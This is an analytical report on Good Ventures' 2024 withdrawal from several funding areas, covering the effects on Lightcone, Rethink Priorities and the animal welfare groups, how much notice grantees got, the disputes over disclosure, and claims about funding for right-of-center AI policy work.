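Moskovitz had once suggested the same answer, but his team told him, politely and in his view correctly, that it was naive to expect critics to accept it. As an example, he said people in San Francisco reviled the couple for supporting Chesa Boudin, a district attorney whom voters later recalled. According to Moskovitz, their only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported him. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and a public statement explaining this had helped only a little.

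The grant records show a closer connection between the couple and Boudin than Moskovitz suggested. In February 2020, the month after Boudin took office, Open Philanthropy recommended $50,000 for San Francisco Rising, a coalition of local groups, because it believed the work could help the city's "recently elected prosecutor" carry out reforms. Good Ventures lists a further $50,000 for the coalition's work on criminal justice. These grants came after the election, so they did not help Boudin win it.

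He did not name the group that received the 2019 grant, but it may have been Real Justice PAC, a political committee that backs reform-minded prosecutors. Open Philanthropy recommended that Tuna personally give it $50,000, which went into an account limited to work in New York State. A record of a later $750,000 grant, which Open Philanthropy restricted to work outside California, dates the earlier support to April 2019. LittleSis' *Donation*, an entry in a database of political and business connections, lists a contribution from the committee to the campaign against Boudin's recall. If he meant this grant, it supports his argument, because the couple still became part of the story even though their money was legally restricted to another state.

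Habryka agreed that critics would still hold Good Ventures responsible for an endowed regranter's choices. He favoured endowing one anyway, because it would have made funding more diverse, which Moskovitz said he wanted. He thought protecting the couple's reputation was a legitimate reason to refuse, but not an altruistic one. Moskovitz remained sympathetic and said they might return to the idea in some years if real plurality proved impossible, but Habryka thought it was already too late.

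The exchange suggests that the official explanation, a lack of time, is incomplete. A single endowment would have spared the couple from having to engage with each new area, but Moskovitz objected that they would still have to answer for the grants. Withdrawing money from an area will not fully separate him from it, however, if people blame him for work he never funded. He complained that outsiders treated him as a follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview even though FTX had run a separate foundation with its own money.

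### The quarrel over Manifest

Some people later attributed the decision to a row over race at Manifest, the forecasting conference held at Lighthaven in June 2024. The organisers wrote in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024) that the event had been a great success by most accounts, and that attendees gave it an average of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They also acknowledged inviting a handful of controversial speakers, whom an article in *The Guardian* and a review on the forum had criticised.

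In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, Maniano (2024) described mostly enjoying Manifest and two related events held around the same time. A Guardian article had already drawn attention to speakers connected with eugenics and with claims about genetic differences between races. Maniano disputed some of the article's details and found no strong evidence of wrongdoing by Lightcone's team, but accepted that the event gave a platform to many problematic people.

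This public quarrel came too late to have caused the exit. When Berger shared *An update from Good Ventures* on 14 June, the foundation had already notified the affected grantees. Maniano posted on 17 June, and the organisers replied after that. Open Philanthropy's first cuts to Lightcone and the couple's greater involvement came before all of this.

An earlier argument about the Manifest conference could have played a part. In 2023 people objected to one of its guests, and in the June 2024 discussion a commenter asked whether Moskovitz's remark about fringe opinions referred to the right-wing writer Richard Hanania. The commenter thought it unfair to blame rationalists for Manifest, because it was no more their event than effective altruism's. Moskovitz replied that rationalists actively made room for such people even in "guest" spaces, and called a forum post from the previous week a stark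 example. He did not name the post, but if it was about Manifest, it illustrated a view he already held when he made the decision.

It is also unclear whether Manifest was the platform he regretted paying for. The commenter believed that most of Manifest's money had come from Open Philanthropy, but the Manifund representative who wrote on the forum that November said Open Philanthropy had never funded the conference. Any support from Good Ventures would therefore have been indirect, most likely through its past grants to Lightcone.

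## What happened to the organisations that lost the money?

Most of the organisations that reported losses kept going, but with smaller budgets or less certainty about the next year. The animal groups fared best, because one new foundation offered to replace most of what they had been getting. Lightcone, the best-documented case in AI safety, had to appeal to the public for money two winters in a row, and in the second Habryka warned that it might close.

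### Lightcone

Lightcone was in financial trouble before June 2024. In 2022 its three big funders were FTX's Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone over the Future Fund's grants. Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Lightcone paid back around half of what the fund had given it and spent a further 15% on legal fees. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also limited its support to LessWrong and some exploratory projects. Lightcone cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million, and survived 2023 partly because Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each.

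The $370,000 exit grant offset little of that fall. It equals less than a month of the $5 million a year by which Lightcone shrank, although FTX caused much of that shrinkage.

The 2024 exit also ended support for LessWrong and the exploratory work. Open Philanthropy had filed the 2023 award under its programme for building the community of people concerned with global catastrophic risks. That may help explain why a rule against "rationality community building" covered a website where researchers publish technical work on AI.

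By Habryka's rough count, Lightcone was left with about a sixth of its 2022 funding. Two of its three big funders, FTX and Open Philanthropy, had gone. Tallinn would pay only half of future recommendations from the third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million, because he and an associated organisation had put up $1.7 million for the FTX settlement as an advance on later donations. By the same count, Open Philanthropy's withdrawal in 2023 and 2024 cost Lightcone about a third of its 2022 funding, no more than the loss of FTX.

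Lightcone's connections in a small field also made it harder to get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main alternative to Good Ventures. The fund has strict rules on conflicts of interest, and about half of the people who recommend its grants had to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with the organisation's staff.

When Habryka published his appeal in November 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and wanted $3 million. In an ordinary year it would have needed about $2 million. The extra million was for mortgage interest on Lighthaven, a former hotel that Lightcone had bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. The interest was $1 million a year, and Lightcone had persuaded the lender to postpone the November 2024 payment until March, so two payments fell within the same twelve months. Habryka offered donors benches with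 plaques for $1,000, and named a garden after someone who gave $150,000.

The appeal brought in just over $2 million, about two thirds of the target. In mid-2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller effective altruist grantmaker, provided enough for Lightcone to make the postponed payment without taking out a loan. Over the whole of 2025, Lightcone used about $3.1 million in donations, which was almost exactly what it received:

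| Use of donations in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs of $3.6 million, less $3.2 million in revenue | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |

Habryka had forecast that Lighthaven would break even in 2025 with revenue of $2.6 million. Revenue was well above that, but costs exceeded his forecast by even more.

Lightcone needed about $2 million to carry on as before in 2026, when only one interest payment was due. It again had less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka wrote that if Lightcone could not raise about $1.4 million, he expected to shut it down and start selling Lighthaven. In June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155, just above his minimum, though the page may not include gifts made by other routes.

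The Survival and Flourishing Fund also agreed to match donations, but at 12.5% instead of 25%, because half of the match went towards the old advance. The matching ran until the end of March 2026, according to *my 2025 donations so far*, whose writer gave Lightcone $100,000 out of respect for Habryka's judgement.

Lightcone kept working on AI throughout. In 2025 it built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop. But it did less work on the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to combine the views of many evaluators and donors, which had helped to distribute over $100 million in five years. Habryka said this was largely due to a lack of funding. Moskovitz wanted more donors to share the funding, but his withdrawal led to less work on a tool that helps them do so.

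It is unclear how much Lightcone would have received if Good Ventures had stayed. Habryka believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of its grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. But he said the exit came before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew its support or how much to give, and he was not sure what it would have decided. He suspected that each extra dollar added less at LessWrong than at many other grantees, because users write most of the site's content.

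Open Philanthropy's own evidence had favoured some of the organisations that lost funding. In 2020 it surveyed about 200 people who were doing work it valued, asked what had helped them get there, and divided each organisation's cost by its weighted influence. The summer programme SPARC had the lowest cost per point, at $9, followed by LessWrong at $46 and 80,000 Hours at $88. SPARC and LessWrong were both later on Todd's list of groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

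The survey has obvious weaknesses. It reached people these organisations had helped and would mostly have missed anyone they had put off. SPARC's figure leaves out the value of its volunteers' time. Still, a grantee looking at these results would have had little reason to expect the two top-ranked organisations to lose their funder.

### Rethink Priorities and the animal groups

The Navigation Fund made the animal groups an offer that Lightcone never got. It said it would maintain funding until the end of 2026 for every recurring grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme could no longer support. The commitment was not binding, but it spared the groups from competing with each other for the same money.

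This secured Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026. Its representative wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that its other invertebrate projects and its wild animal projects still lacked secure funding. The Navigation Fund's offer did not cover the wild animal work, according to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money for digital sentience research but had no long-term commitments. The representative worried most about what would happen after the first year or two.

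A year later Rethink Priorities was still a substantial organisation. In *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, Davis, kierangreig and colleagues (2025) put its core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million and thought it could make good use of at least $9.3 million.

Rethink Priorities also kept working on subjects that Good Ventures would not fund. In 2025 it developed a Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. It also estimated how many digital minds there might be by 2050. The new projects it announced for 2026 included an AI Cognition Initiative and a fund for neglected animals.

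Part of the money for this work came from Tallinn. Longterm Wiki's database entry *Grant* lists $166,000 from him in 2025, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for the team that built the model. This equals about 2% of Rethink Priorities' core budget for 2026. Rethink Priorities worked on many other subjects, including global health and surveys, so it could absorb a loss that would have closed a group devoted only to digital minds.

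Wild Animal Initiative was less able to absorb its loss. Its income from donors other than Open Philanthropy had already dropped from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023, and it had been spending reserves on new staff because it expected fundraising to recover. The Navigation Fund planned to give it about $1 million to cover the second half of 2026. That would pay for three more months at the charity's existing spending rate of around $4 million a year.

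Wild Animal Initiative had warned before the offer that another large donor "could make up the funds, but not the security." It had used Open Philanthropy's money to expand because it understood how Open Philanthropy made decisions and had watched it enter new fields carefully, whereas a new foundation had no such record. The charity thought the Navigation Fund would probably renew its support for 2027 but probably not for 2028.

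Wild Animal Initiative therefore still planned to cut its budget, most likely by about 40%. Most staff would keep their jobs. The cuts would fall on its grants to academic researchers, who may never have dealt with Good Ventures, and it expected to reduce those grants by 50–80%. It aimed to fund its whole budget without Open Philanthropy or the Navigation Fund by the end of 2027, and asked especially for gifts of $10,000 or less so that it would not rely on a single funder again.

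The Shrimp Welfare Project also gained roughly one extra year. Its core grant mainly paid for overheads, so the project could tell new donors that their money would go directly to additional stunning equipment.

### Leaf

Leaf, which works with high school students, is the clearest confirmed case of an outreach organisation losing funding. In November 2024 its head knew of no other funder that had replaced the grants Leaf could no longer get from Open Philanthropy.

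The EA Infrastructure Fund was willing to support such work, and Leaf's head worked at the fund for a few hours a week. Todd listed Non-trivial, an organisation similar to Leaf, as having a $1 million funding gap.

### How far other donors filled the gap

Todd showed no calculation for his guesses that the affected AI safety groups could reach only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. He had read applications as a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, so he could compare the weakest projects that got money with the strongest ones that didn't, which is a reasonable basis for estimating the bar. The 25% is a weaker guess, because it depends on how much every donor in the field was giving and to whom, and he would have seen only part of that.

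Open Philanthropy's assumption of logarithmic returns provides a way to check the two guesses against each other. If a set of groups could raise only a quarter of what they would get with Good Ventures in the market, their next dollar should be worth about four times as much. Todd's range is lower, as one would expect if other donors had noticed the gap and moved some of their money towards it without closing it.

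The Survival and Flourishing Fund responded by giving over $19 million, against a target of $5 million to $15 million. Only part of this replaced money lost in the exit. For example, the Center for AI Safety and its political action fund together received $2.7 million, about a seventh of the total, and Todd did not list them among the groups that Good Ventures had dropped. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had given away another $5 million or $10 million. Todd thought the list was not very reliable, since the recommenders had spent less effort on those cases, but it suggests that they still had projects they liked when the money ran out.

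Some individuals gave more when they heard about the gap. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who held shares in OpenAI, commented that Todd's post had convinced him to sell an extra $200,000 of them so that he could donate quickly. Todd expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years as AI safety became more mainstream. This was too optimistic for Lightcone, which still depended mostly on individuals at the end of 2025, even though Coefficient Giving had more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures that year.

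The animal groups did better partly because they needed less money. One foundation could fund all of Open Philanthropy's former animal grantees for about a year, and its founder was already interested in unusual causes. The largest alternative funder of AI safety was already giving more than it had planned and had particular reasons to give Lightcone less.

### How much notice did grantees get?

One commenter on Berger's announcement argued that a dominant funder owes more notice than an ordinary one. The commenter wrote that a past grant does not bind a foundation forever, but that the foundation's earlier decisions have often helped put its grantees in a difficult position. Grantees may have hired staff or neglected other donors because the money seemed safe. The duty to give notice is stronger when the funder leaves for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work.

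The commenter compared this to American rules on mass layoffs, which require more warning than an employer must give a single worker. After a factory closes, hundreds of people look for similar jobs in the same town at once. Similarly, when a funder leaves a whole field, its former grantees approach the few remaining donors in the same months, so each has a worse chance than if it had lost its grant alone.

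*An update from Good Ventures* gave no timetable, but the grantees' accounts show how long some of the money lasted after June 2024:

| Grantee | Existing support ran until | Time after the announcement | Known exit grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | June 2026 | 24 months | None reported |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | End of 2025 | 18 months | None reported |
| New York University's wild animal programme | August 2025 | 14 months | $200,000 in July 2024 |
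| Lightcone | 2025 at the latest | 18 months at most | $370,000 in 2023, for work outside LessWrong |

The differences seem to depend mainly on where each grantee was in its funding cycle. Wild Animal Initiative had two years of funding left because it happened to be one year into a three-year, $6 million grant. The New York University programme received an exit grant, described as operational support in Longterm Wiki's copy of the record, that was close to one year of its funding. Lightcone's award covered two years from 2023, but the organisation had almost nothing left in the bank by November 2024.

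Fourteen to 24 months is a fair amount of warning for charities that depend on annual grants. Wild Animal Initiative said it had "just enough time to not panic". Berger still apologised to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it. Wild Animal Initiative had to start planning cuts well before the money ran out, because spending at the old rate until June 2026 would have used up its reserves and left it with half its income. Time alone would not have solved this, since the charity knew of only one other funder that was interested in its work and could give on Open Philanthropy's scale.

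A strict duty to give long notice would have drawbacks too. Money spent on leaving one field is not available for others, and a foundation that expects a slow, expensive exit may be less willing to try a neglected cause. In Lightcone's case, several more years of grants would also have prolonged the responsibility that Moskovitz wanted to end. That reason does not apply to work on wild animal or shrimp welfare, where Good Ventures had no quarrel with the grantees and another year of support for all of them would have been a very small part of its budget. The Navigation Fund ended up paying for roughly that extra year.

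## What could grantees outside the affected areas infer?

Good Ventures directly notified only the grantees it was dropping. Other grantees learned of the 2024 exit from a short statement that named no areas, and then from forum comments, rumours and news of who had lost funding. They did not know what rule Good Ventures was applying, but they could use some of its results to guess whether it might exclude them too.

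Grantees can learn about a funder's rules from a cut to another group only if the cut is much more likely under some possible rules than under others. An AI safety group could learn little from the exit from shrimp welfare, because a foundation choosing between topics could easily have made that decision, and so could one avoiding controversial associations. Lightcone's exclusion was far more informative, because Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still wanted to fund, so a rule about research topics alone could not explain it.

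### Topics or associations?

If Good Ventures had chosen what to cut by topic, grantees working on other topics were safe. But if it had cut ties to particular communities, people or ideas, those grantees also had to think about their partners, their events and perhaps their staff's opinions.

Much of the evidence supports the first reading. Good Ventures described the areas it was leaving as sub-causes, and its exits from wild animal and invertebrate welfare were defined by subject. Moskovitz wrote in June 2024 that Good Ventures was "still going to be funding a lot of weird things", and that AI safety deserved more of the couple's limited energy. Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving from all donors then more than doubled in 2025. This is good evidence that the topic was safe, but weak evidence about any one organisation, since a funder can spend more on a field while refusing to support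 some groups in it.

Good Ventures' money also continued to reach people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk. He added that several grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies, and that he thought such criticism was too rare.

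Some readers doubted him, so he later posted examples that a colleague had collected. A reader noticed that the list included a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. The error affected two of the names, but the other examples suggest that a grantee could hold unwelcome opinions about AI and keep its grant.

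Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics. He thought Good Ventures was much less happy to do so, and that public criticism of the foundation or of Moskovitz could affect whether a grant went through. He called this his "honest best guess" and gave no example of a grantee who had lost money because of such criticism.

The first evidence for the second reading is Lightcone, which could not regain its funding by showing that it reduced AI risk. Other groups with close ties to the rationality community had reason to expect the same treatment.

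A LessWrong commenter, apparently Habryka, described a stricter rule. He wrote that if an organisation worked at all in an excluded area, Open Philanthropy could not really fund its other work either, except perhaps when the excluded work was a very small part of the total. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed this to him and would probably confirm it to anyone who asked. He had also heard of organisations that took strong hints from Open Philanthropy to mean they might lose everything if they started working in one of these areas.

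His claim is second-hand, but his readers could check it, which is a reason to take it seriously. His examples were Lightcone, the summer programmes SPARC and ESPR, and groups in the Czech Republic that worked on AI safety and rationality. All of them belonged to or were close to the rationality community, so they are poor evidence of what would happen to an organisation that did a little work on insects. Rethink Priorities, which works on many subjects, described its losses area by area.

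Habryka had made a much broader claim in a comment that a Manifund representative reposted in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*. He could not think of anyone he would credit with creating or shaping the AI safety field who could still get Open Philanthropy funding. He believed Open Philanthropy would never tell grantees to avoid controversy, because the request could itself cause a scandal. Instead, it would give less and less to anyone who was not "the kind of person who gets the hint".

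He labelled the comment as speculation, though he was confident about the general trend. Some of his examples had other explanations. He attributed the lack of funding for the Alignment Research Center, a technical AI safety group, to a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser later wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and would do so again, depending partly on how much more money the centre could use. The list is therefore better evidence of what a well-connected former grantee believed than of what Good Ventures would refuse to fund. But grantees who heard about it and had no official list to compare it with could reasonably have become more cautious.

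Good Ventures seems to have chosen its cuts by topic in animal welfare and by association in the rationality community. An AI safety grantee could therefore judge its risk of losing funding better from its ties to that community than from its research topic. A group that shared staff, events or donors with Lightcone had more reason to worry about Lightcone's treatment than a university laboratory without such ties, which had little.

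### A worked example

Even a small risk of losing a funder can change what a grantee does. In a hypothetical example, an AI safety group has a budget of $2 million a year, and one funder provides $1.6 million, or 80%, of it. The group also runs a small side project, such as a conference with a community the funder may dislike. It values the project at $100,000 a year after costs.

The funder has not asked the group to end the conference. If the group ends it anyway to protect its grant, that is an anticipatory adjustment: a change that a grantee makes to avoid losing a funder who has not asked for the change. It makes financial sense when the expected loss from keeping the project is greater than the project's value:

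- chance of losing the funder × $1.6 million > $100,000
- chance of losing the funder > 6.25%

If the funder provides 30% of the budget, the group has $600,000 at risk and the threshold rises to 16.7%. The less dependent group can accept more than twice the risk for the same project. The 80% figure is realistic for AI safety, since Todd reported that organisations able to get Good Ventures grants often received about 80% of their funding from it.

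News about another organisation can push a grantee past the threshold. Suppose a group at first thinks there is a 20% chance that its funder excludes people for their associations. It believes the conference would give it a 15% chance of losing the grant if the funder does this, and a 1% chance if the funder cares only about topics. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 1% = 3.8%, and the group keeps the conference.

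The funder then drops another AI safety group. The grantee thinks this was four times as likely if the funder judges associations, so it now gives the two rules equal odds. The overall chance becomes 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 1%, or 8%, and the grantee cancels the conference, although neither the conference nor its own grant has changed.

An unclear boundary makes this worse because it also deters projects that the funder would have accepted. Suppose ten grantees like this one each have a different $100,000 project, and the funder would object to exactly one. If the funder says which one, only that grantee drops its project. If the grantees know only that one project in ten is unacceptable, each faces a 10% risk. That is above the 6.25% threshold, so all ten drop their projects, including $900,000 worth of work a year that the funder would not have objected to.

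If each of the ten instead relied on the funder for 30% of its budget, a 10% risk would be below the threshold, so all ten would continue and one would lose its grant. An unclear boundary therefore causes the most unnecessary caution among the grantees that depend most on the funder.

The example leaves out several things that would make a grantee bolder. The grantee could ask the funder first, if someone there was able to answer. The funder might reduce the grant instead of ending it. Other donors might also replace some of the lost money, and if they replaced half, the threshold would double to 12.5%.

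A grantee that cares about the whole field should also consider how the funder would otherwise spend the money. If the funder would spend the same $1.6 million on work three quarters as valuable, the field would lose the equivalent of only $400,000, and the threshold would be 25%. Few people who run an organisation and know its staff will find it easy to think about its closure this way.

Other omissions would make a grantee more cautious. A group that loses a main funder can have to lay off staff and can lose several years of expected grants, so the damage may exceed one year's money. Some of what a group gives up when it adjusts is also hard to quantify. Habryka told Moskovitz that communities working on very complicated subjects need people who will follow arguments to conclusions that others shun. If he is right, a habit of dropping risky projects could do more harm than losing the projects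 themselves.

### The filter inside Open Philanthropy

Grantees who asked first might not have gotten a reliable answer, because the staff were themselves trying to predict what Good Ventures would accept. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode from April 2025, Habryka claimed that a good project with little risk to Moskovitz's reputation could still fail to get a recommendation if the low risk wasn't obvious, because staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

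Suppose a project looks controversial at first but turns out to be harmless on closer study. Staff who can easily talk to the donor will explain this and recommend the grant. If they get only a few such conversations, they have to save them for the largest or most important cases, and they drop smaller projects that need an explanation along with the ones that really are risky. A grantee then has to worry about how its work would look to someone who gave it very little time, even if the donor would have approved it after a full discussion.

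The claim fits Berger's higher bar for grants that could take up Good Ventures' attention, and Moskovitz's complaint that he had no time to know every grantee. But neither said that a grant's harmlessness had to be obvious. That part comes from Habryka, who was no longer a grantee when he said it.

The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and said nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about that. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record a separate episode. It declined but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end of Habryka's episode and linked from the episode's page. They also offered to record an episode with anyone else who wanted to argue against Habryka.

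In the lukeprog thread in November 2024, Muehlhauser had already given his view of how Open Philanthropy made such decisions. He wrote that his organisation, like most funders, turned down the vast majority of opportunities, and that people could not infer the reason from a refusal alone. Very often, he said, the staff thought the work was good or important but were not the right people to fund it or had other priorities that quarter. He considered Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders they advised.

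He also said that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other donors on catastrophic risks. In the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to organisations in the field, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. These donors declined most recommendations, but groups that Open Philanthropy wanted to support often got money from one of them. He encouraged groups to apply even if they did not suit Good Ventures.

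Muehlhauser was responding to general misconceptions rather than to Habryka's later claim, and both accounts could be true. A grantmaker who expected Good Ventures to dislike a project could honestly call it a poor fit. However, the money from other donors is good evidence that a group that didn't suit Good Ventures could still reach some of the other donors Open Philanthropy advised. In the worked example, such donors would raise the threshold because they would make the funder's grant easier to replace.

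Habryka replied that the post gave too strong an impression that nothing had changed. Muehlhauser agreed that a lot had changed, but said he had been correcting misconceptions rather than describing the changes.

Habryka also suspected that the filter could affect how staff assessed the work. He argued that Open Philanthropy depended on staying "in-sync" with Good Ventures, and that long disagreements tend to pull people and organisations apart. He therefore expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of a project's value to be less accurate where Good Ventures had strong views. This bias is plausible, but he did not point to an estimate that it had distorted.

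Habryka argued in June 2024 that Open Philanthropy's staff would keep taking Moskovitz's reputation into account even when they advised other donors. If he was right, donors who relied on the same staff might not be fully independent of Moskovitz's preferences. Habryka thought that if Open Philanthropy attracted another donor giving more than about $200 million, some of its staff should ideally leave and set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz replied that, as far as he knew, he did not get in the way of the existing partners at all, and that he would even be happy to leave the board. Another commenter thought Habryka was too pessimistic about the long run, since many think tanks start with one funder and later build a separate reputation by advising others.

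Muehlhauser said that other donors had funded some of the groups Good Ventures left, which makes the strongest version of Habryka's worry unlikely. Staff were evidently willing to recommend at least some work that Good Ventures no longer wanted to fund. They may still have been slower to recommend other projects, and a rejected applicant could not have told whether that had happened to them.

### The dispute over disclosure

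A public list of closed areas would have removed some of this guesswork. Jason, a commenter in the lukeprog thread, made the fullest argument for one. He thought a funder so important to a field owed people "fairly high transparency" about the niches it would not support, so that they could adjust. He did not criticise Good Ventures for refusing work that conflicted with its values.

Someone who cared about a closed area might decide to earn money and donate it instead of taking a job there, and people thinking of moving into the area needed to know it was closed before they gave up other careers. Jason noticed that Muehlhauser's post mentioned recommending right-of-center AI policy work to "several funders" without naming Good Ventures, and asked whether the omission meant anything. Muehlhauser did not confirm that Good Ventures had ruled out some of this work until Jason asked. Most readers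 would have missed the omission, and Habryka thought the majority had taken the post to mean that there was no such limit.

Other donors needed the information too. One commenter in the June 2024 discussion pointed out that Berger had invited funders to contact him about digital minds research but had named none of the areas Good Ventures was leaving. Potential donors to wild animal or invertebrate welfare might never learn that those fields were short of money. Another commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy's staff would identify the grants they would have recommended under the old policy, because he and other donors might want to fund them.

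People might also mistake the couple's preferences for a judgement about which work did the most good. One commenter had met people who treated Open Philanthropy's budget split as a guide to spending their own money or time. He wanted the organisation to say more often that some priorities reflected the views of Moskovitz, Tuna and its executives, including private views that others might not share.

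Moskovitz said he shared less because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". He mainly meant attacks from effective altruists, whose attitude he summed up as "give an inch, fight a mile". When people asked why Good Ventures had not explained itself more fully on the forum, he answered that it had tried explaining things there before.

In a comment reposted in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Habryka said that Open Philanthropy could not be open about its limits because doing so might make people annoyed with Moskovitz, and that this left grantees with a "terrible fog" around its thinking. Another reader, who was grateful to Moskovitz for taking part in the June discussion, suggested that the recent decline in openness had made the arguments worse, because more confusion built up out of sight and came out once someone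 was there to answer questions.

Moskovitz's objection applies most strongly to explaining individual refusals. If a funder explains a refusal, the rejected group may dispute the facts, and other groups may ask why they were treated differently. A list of closed areas without reasons would have given critics less to dispute, and Good Ventures could have described most of the animal welfare exits in a few words. Some groups had reasons to avoid publicity, but Good Ventures could have named the areas without naming its former grantees. Staying silent also made it harder for other donors to take over, as Moskovitz hoped they would, although Open Philanthropy was already approaching some of them privately.

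The rationality community would have been much harder to put on a list. Good Ventures would have had to say publicly that it was avoiding a group of people, then decide how close an organisation could be to them before it lost its funding. People were already asking Moskovitz to debate such borders. Private answers from programme officers would have exposed him to less criticism, but a grantee would have had to reveal its interest in a doubtful project to ask. The officers did not always have a precise answer either. Muehlhauser said that even the limit on political work that Good Ventures had explained to his team was "somewhat fuzzy", and he thought it might shift.

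## Was AI policy work on the political right really closed to funding?

Some of it was, but much less than many outsiders believed. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. It still funded work that engaged with politicians of both parties, and conservative groups could still apply to Open Philanthropy for other donors' money. But nobody published what Good Ventures would and wouldn't fund, and in autumn 2024 people argued about it from second-hand reports, old grants and a few sentences from one grantmaker.

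They also used "right-of-center" to describe different things: an openly conservative organisation, a nonpartisan one that worked with Republicans as well as Democrats, or a project by people of any politics that aimed to persuade conservatives. A funder could easily accept one of these and refuse another.

### Habryka's claim

Habryka made the broadest version of the claim in a LessWrong comment, where he wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He blamed Moskovitz, who he said was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with anything that looked right-wing. The Manifund representative copied the comment into *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* on 6 November 2024, the day after the American presidential election.

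From this he inferred that AI policy groups funded by Open Philanthropy would avoid engaging with conservatives, because they might lose all of that funding if they did. He expected this incentive, backed by billions of dollars, to polarize AI policy.

Habryka had labelled the comment as speculation, and his evidence was second-hand. When a reader asked for examples of right-leaning projects that Moskovitz's politics had ruled out, he said he knew of no public ones and did not want to disclose what he had heard in private. His discretion was reasonable, but it meant readers could not check any specific case.

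Another LessWrong commenter partly agreed with him. This commenter was less bothered by funders "playing politics" and did not object to Open Philanthropy dropping parts of the rationality community, but agreed that it would not fund work associated with the right and thought that many of the "bipartisan" projects it funded leaned left. The commenter suggested asking what share of a bipartisan group's staff were Republicans. A group whose staff were 90% Democrats could still do real bipartisan work, but it might have few Republican contacts and a shallow grasp of Republican positions. This commenter did not name any groups either.

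A third person brought up the Horizon Fellowship, which deliberately places fellows in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices. Habryka then narrowed his claim considerably. He agreed that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work and did not require grantees to be on the left. He also thought that many of its staff would love to fund more groups on the right, but that Moskovitz's constraints prevented them.

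He still expected Horizon's funding to be in danger if, for example, a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the programme. He saw no similar danger on the left. He thought Horizon was safer than most because it made few public statements and would probably change its messaging if Open Philanthropy asked. He was speculating about how Good Ventures would react and did not describe a case in which it had reacted this way.

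The narrower claim is more plausible than the original, but the Manifund representative's copy did not include it. Another commenter added it to the thread on 8 November, after people had started arguing about the stronger version.

### "This is false"

The first denial came on 7 November from Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community. He quoted Habryka's sentence about right-of-center policy work and added only "This is false."

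Robinson was senior enough that he could well have known Open Philanthropy's leaders and their views, but he did not say how he knew. Several readers marked his comment as helpful. One of them said he was glad the head of an organisation had responded at all, though he wished for more detail. Another reader thought the comment helped only as reassurance from an authority figure.

Robinson's denial of such a sweeping claim carries little information. It would be true if Open Philanthropy had supported one mildly conservative policy group anywhere in the world, even if Good Ventures had refused nearly every conservative AI group in the United States. Habryka complained that Robinson had contradicted him without evidence. He drafted the correction he thought Robinson should have written, which was that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political organisations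 but would sometimes do so when the work looked good enough.

Other people did offer examples, which vary in how much they bear on AI policy in 2024:

| Grantee | Work | Date | Relevance to the 2024 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civita, a Norwegian think tank | Building conservative support for foreign aid | Not given | Low: outside American politics |
| Niskanen Center | Immigration policy, with three grants | Not given | Low: centrist, and not AI policy |
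| Nolan Center for Justice, part of the American Conservative Union | Criminal justice reform | 2021 | Low: clearly conservative, but too early |
| Horizon Fellowship | Fellows in congressional offices of both parties | Current in late 2024 | High for bipartisan work; low for conservative groups |

Max Nadeau found Civita on Open Philanthropy's page about its aid policy programme, which described the work as building "right-of-center support". Habryka objected that he had been talking about American politics, and that "right-of-center" means something quite different in Norway. His original sentence was not limited to the United States, but his explanation depended on Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, which would give a foundation little reason to avoid Norwegian conservatives.

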